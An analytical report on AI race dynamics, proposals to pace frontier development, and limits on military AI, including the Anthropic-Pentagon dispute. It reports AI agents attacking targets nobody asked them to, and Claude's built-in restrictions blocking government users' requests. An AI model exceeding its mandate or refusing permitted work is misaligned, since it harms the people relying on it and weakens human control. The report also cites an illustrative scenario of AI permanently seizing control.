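Economists and philosophers have also studied such races with formal models, in which each side chooses how much safety to give up for speed. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman give each team a capability and let it choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winning team's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

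How much safety the winner keeps depends on its lead and on the teams' enmity. With an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for its rival to succeed as to succeed itself. With an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the result is

winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chose more safety than this, the second team could cut its own safety, win, and be better off. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.2, so disaster follows four times out of five. With an enmity of 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5. The more capable team wins in both cases, but to stay ahead it gives up most or half of its safety.

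The Anh Han and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, ask when careless developers drive out careful ones. In their model, a careless developer moves *k* times as fast but has a probability *p* of a disaster that costs it everything. When the prize for winning is much larger than other profits, two careful developers do better than two careless ones if

*p* > 1 − 1/*k*.

But carelessness still spreads unless *p* > 1 − 1/(3*k*), because a careless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize. If skipping safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When *p* is between them, both developers would gain from a binding safety agreement, but without one, a careful developer risks losing the prize to a careless rival.

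Both models assume that a small advantage decides the race, so they aren't evidence for premise 4. They show what follows if the premise is true. Han and colleagues also assume that the developers start level, whereas the United States has a lead of several months that it can use for safety work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, so publishing precise measurements of a narrow gap could increase the pressure to skip tests.

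### Amodei's two essays

The size of the lead became a practical question in September 2026, when Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating limits among democracies, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

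Most estimates put the American lead over China at less than a year. Amodei nevertheless maintained that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice that lead, because he wanted export controls to lengthen it, as he had in 2025.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation and rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his five principles is a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, Parekh (2026) gives the proposed legal wait as 60 to 90 days, which is the source of the two and three months in the table. Another principle would let an agency block the training or deployment of a model until its safety had caught up with its capability. Such a block has no fixed length, so it could cause a much longer delay than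 the waiting period.

Anthropic also announced that it will not use a new frontier model for capability research for the first 14 days after training, and that it has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei acknowledged that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimates that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China.

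Another American company would therefore be the first to gain from Anthropic's delay, probably OpenAI, whose best model was about level with Anthropic's in November. But Parekh reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai point out that Anthropic had earlier concluded that a laboratory would achieve much less by pausing alone. A law making every American developer wait would remove this problem within the United States, leaving only foreign rivals free to continue.

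### A gift to China, or containment

Leavy, who called the plan a gift to China, thinks it would also weaken American open-weight models, because Amodei wants developers to withdraw dangerous models and open-weight developers could not do so. Leavy reports that users downloaded Alibaba's open model Qwen three billion times in six months. This is good evidence that a country can spread its technology widely while trailing at the frontier. It also weakens the case against delay, because China won those users while months behind, and faster progress at the American frontier did not prevent that.

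*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer to such critics, which is that the United States has other ways to slow China, must weigh the race against the need for safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei asks Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips. Given the numbers above, his answer is convincing for one or two delays, but whether it holds for a long series depends on whether the controls work.

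Chinese critics had the opposite objection. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

Xiang has identified a real conflict in the plan. Export controls give American safety work more time, but they also give China a reason to refuse the agreement that Amodei eventually wants. Leavy criticizes the delay as a gift to China, while the ministry criticizes the controls as a scheme to contain it. The plan cannot easily be both, and its net effect on the American lead depends on whether the delay shrinks that lead more than the controls extend it.

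Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities matter, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model does not by itself produce military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy and engineers. Premise 4 is weakest on this point. If China led by two months under today's conditions, American companies could probably catch up much as Chinese companies do now.

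### A deal that binds both sides

Several groups have proposed ways to make both countries wait, which would leave the lead unchanged. The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, urged American and Chinese officials to discuss the loss of human control over frontier models in their dialogue that September. IFP, a think tank that promotes technological progress, wants the two governments to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification methods.

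Others want firm caps. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want Washington and Beijing to head a group of countries that would limit how large AI training runs can be and forbid dangerous research. Their plan includes verification because neither side trusts the other. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a cruder cap on the electrical capacity of new data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide, so this would be easier to check than a rule about software. But if both sides could add the same amount of capacity, the United States would keep its present advantage in compute.

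China would probably object to that. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China will never accept an agreement that makes it permanently second. They want the United States to threaten to throttle Chinese AI development, then give up that threat in exchange for a mutual slowdown. This would turn the conflict Xiang complained about into a bargain if Washington is willing to relax the controls, which Amodei wants to keep.

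NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, expects any such deal to hurt the United States. It argues that China has often accepted the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations, whereas American courts enforce treaties. Trade agreements are an imperfect guide, because a government that feared losing control of its own AI would have a selfish reason to comply. But the risk that only one side would comply makes verification very important.

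In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls it "complete BS" that China would keep going if America slowed down. Neither his view nor the opposing one has been tested, because the United States has never slowed down. The two governments have begun to talk. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that after meeting Xi in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

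### When AI builds better AI

The formula also leaves out the greater value of early months if AI comes to do most AI research. Suppose that each country's models improve by one unit a month until they can do this, and by three units a month afterwards. A leader with a seven-month lead would be 21 units ahead, instead of seven, when the follower reached that threshold. If safety delays had turned the lead into a two-month deficit, the follower would be six units ahead when the leader reached it. Those nine months of delay would set the leader back 27 units relative to the follower, instead of nine, and the follower's advantage might last.

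Acceleration also changes the cost of the proposed wait. While a company waits to use its new model for research, it can continue with the old one. If the new model would make research *f* times as fast, a wait of *w* months costs

*w* × (1 − 1/*f*)

months of progress at the new speed. For a wait of two and a half months, the loss is half a month if the new model speeds up research by 25%, and two months if it makes research five times as fast. The two- and three-month delays in the table therefore overstate what the wait costs today, and come close to the real cost only when AI does most of the work.

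Amodei believes the acceleration began around the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's index is consistent with this, since the public record rose about 14 points between June and November, roughly its usual gain for a year. But a few large releases can produce a jump without a lasting change in speed. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) also reported that two strong models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

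If AI progress does accelerate, both sides of the argument get stronger, because falling behind and making a hasty mistake would both be harder to reverse. The AI Futures Project illustrates the choice with invented numbers. At full speed, going from AI that automates all programming to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI permanently takes control from people. Using the American lead for safety work cuts that chance to about 40% and still keeps the United States ahead of China, though by a smaller margin.

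## Ethical limits on military uses of AI

The main limits on military use of AI are rules about machines that choose whom to kill, and contracts in which an AI company rules out certain uses of its product. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, argues against such caution, saying that in military AI "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*).

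### Waiting for a human

The case for Hegseth's view begins with time. Suppose a missile flying at 700 metres a second appears over the horizon 30 km from a ship. It will hit in about 43 seconds. If detection and the interceptor's flight take 13 of these, the crew has 30 seconds left for decisions. Let *t* be this remaining time and *a* the time a person needs to approve each shot. The crew can then engage at most

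*t* ÷ *a*

missiles. With five seconds per approval, that is six. If the enemy fires ten, nobody shoots at the last four, whereas a computer that needs no approval can keep firing until it runs out of interceptors. An enemy who knows that the crew must approve each shot can choose the size of the attack accordingly.

Jamming creates a different problem, because an operator can't approve a shot without a working radio link. In the war in Ukraine, both armies jam the signals that control small attack drones, often as the drones near their targets. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported that self-guiding drones hit their targets about 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for manually controlled drones. These are rough wartime estimates, but even half that improvement would be a large military advantage.

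Premise 1 therefore holds under some fighting conditions. Premise 2 is weaker, because a person can often make the decision in advance. A ship's captain can switch the defences to automatic when an attack begins, and a drone operator can pick the target before the signal fails. The hard case is a drone that must search for targets while out of contact, because nobody can have chosen the particular vehicle it finds. In that case, a force that insists on human approval has to use another weapon or let the target go.

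Systems that fire faster also make mistakes faster. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three allied airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later criticised how heavily the crews had relied on automatic operation.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, does not require a "human in the loop" to approve every shot. It applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. These weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that judgment can consist of deciding to launch the weapon. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular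 weapon system".

The directive mainly adds a review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need".

Weapons that strike only targets chosen by an operator are exempt from the review. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, including the Phalanx gun, which the navy has used since 1980. The exemptions cover missile defence and the last stretch of a jammed drone's flight, where waiting for a human would be most dangerous.

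The present definition may also miss some important software. A program could pick hundreds of targets for ordinary missiles without counting as an autonomous weapon, as long as a person approves each strike, however briefly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a rushed revision could endanger American troops and allies if it shortened testing. The 90 days ended in early September, but the latest version the department is known to have published is from January 2023.

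### Whether the directive has delayed a weapon

There is almost no public evidence that the directive has delayed anything. In 2023, Breaking Defense cited an official statement that apparently no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the Pentagon had granted waivers. Later official statements were more ambiguous. The record would not show whether engineers had dropped ideas to avoid the review, so the directive may have had some unmeasured effect.

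Delays caused by ordinary procurement are easier to document. The Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, was supposed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years but reportedly delivered only hundreds, because some were unreliable, expensive or slow to make. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to speed up the Pentagon's historically lengthy approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. The command is to begin work by October 2027, a year after Hegseth proposed it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

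### Google and Project Maven

Suppliers can also limit how a military uses AI. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to identify objects in drone video with software, and Google became one of its contractors. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 the company announced it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. Soon afterwards it published the pledge on weapons that it dropped in 2025.

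Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company, became its main software supplier, and in February 2024 American forces used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. By 2025 Palantir's contract for the system was worth up to $1.3 billion. Google's departure may have delayed the project by some months in 2018 and 2019, but no one has published an estimate of the delay. The military could replace Google because other companies also had software that could recognise objects in video.

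Google gave up more than the Pentagon did. In October 2018 it also withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion military cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It later returned to military work, and its Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the internal AI platform the Pentagon launched in December 2025.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details the terms and the dispute that followed. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.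 Anthropic could not enforce these two limits technically or see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. The limit on weapons was therefore based partly on doubts about Claude's reliability.

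Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the military needed it.

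On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the label and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed in early March, but on 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator was still writing to Amodei that "we are very close here".

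The Pentagon had based the sanctions on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the sanctions in March and ruled in August that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second law. In April it refused to suspend the label, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the needs of a military at war. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, partly because restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The dissenting judge,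 Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

The label therefore still bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to the rehearing.

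### What the military lost

The Pentagon's best argument is about its dependence on AI suppliers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, points to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander who plans around a model has to know that it will work when needed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two limits, but only if officials called the company in real time to ask. If that is accurate, the armed forces would have had to wait for the company's approval as well as their own.

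There is little evidence that the limits ever interfered with military operations. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. The refusals described in the California ruling happened at a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's statement that humans made the final decisions, and a ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not have prevented that use of AI.

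The Pentagon's own ban took away far more than Anthropic's limits had, because the limits ruled out only two uses of Claude and the ban ended all the others. But the Pentagon had other suppliers. It had made similar agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Google and xAI in July. OpenAI announced a new deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included its own "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater".

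OpenAI's best model was about level with Anthropic's in November 2026, and both companies were months ahead of their Chinese rivals. The military therefore probably lost little lasting capability, although its staff and contractors had to rebuild tools around other models. No public test compares how well the replacements do the same work. Some agencies evidently still wanted Anthropic's models. By April, the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying the company's new model, Mythos, which is especially good at finding software flaws.

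The outcome might have been different if every leading company had insisted on the same limits. The government could then have forced a company to cooperate or adapted an open-weight model, whose developer cannot monitor or stop its use, but either option might have meant a weaker model or a delay. The loss might still be small for autonomous weapons, because the software that guides a drone to its target is usually a compact image-recognition program, not a chatbot. A frontier model would matter more for surveillance, which requires reading and connecting millions of records.

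### What Anthropic lost

The sanctions threatened Anthropic more than losing the contract did. The company told the California court that the sanctions could reduce its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the US Food and Drug Administration. The estimates were Anthropic's own, made as a party to the case, but the government did not rebut them. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen, but Lin attributed the rise to the suspension of the sanctions.

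Losing billions in revenue would have left Anthropic with less to spend on chips, but most of the threatened loss came from the government's punishment, which went well beyond switching to another supplier. Anthropic also did not fall behind its rivals, since it set a new record for combined benchmark scores in November.

### What Russia and China have fielded

Russia does not appear to be ahead of Ukraine and its Western suppliers in military AI, as it should be if ethical limits held back development. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in 2025 that a new Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. But Ukraine also deploys drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission, as Arbel and Tokson note. Both armies adopted autonomy because of jamming, and each copies what works for the other. The V2U's computer came from a Chinese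 company and used an American Nvidia chip, so the drone depended more on foreign industry than on a lack of rules.

Russia also found a way to counter jamming that kept humans in control. In 2024 its forces began using large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which lets the operator see and steer until impact. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag, but it can't be jammed. Russia opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons, yet it relied heavily on this substitute for autonomy, and Ukraine soon copied the drones.

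China's capabilities are harder to judge because it has not fought a major war since 1979. It displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines at a parade in September 2025, but a parade does not show how autonomous they are. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese military articles in 2024 and found experts worried about poor data, weak networks and unreliable AI. China's clearest advantage is in manufacturing. It makes most of the world's small civilian drones and many of the parts that both Russia and Ukraine use, and the United States would not gain any more motors or batteries by dropping Directive 3000.09.

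### The decision in Geneva

Countries could come to share some of these limits through a treaty. On 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed in Geneva to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. More than 100 countries had wanted a binding treaty, and seven of them proposed negotiating it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. But the convention works by consensus, and Russia objected. The conference settled for an instrument that "may not carry any legal obligations", and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that talks will continue until 2028.

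Any party can block the result, so the countries that want a ban may eventually write one among themselves. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they judged that the threat from Russia made it too dangerous to keep a limit that Russia did not share.
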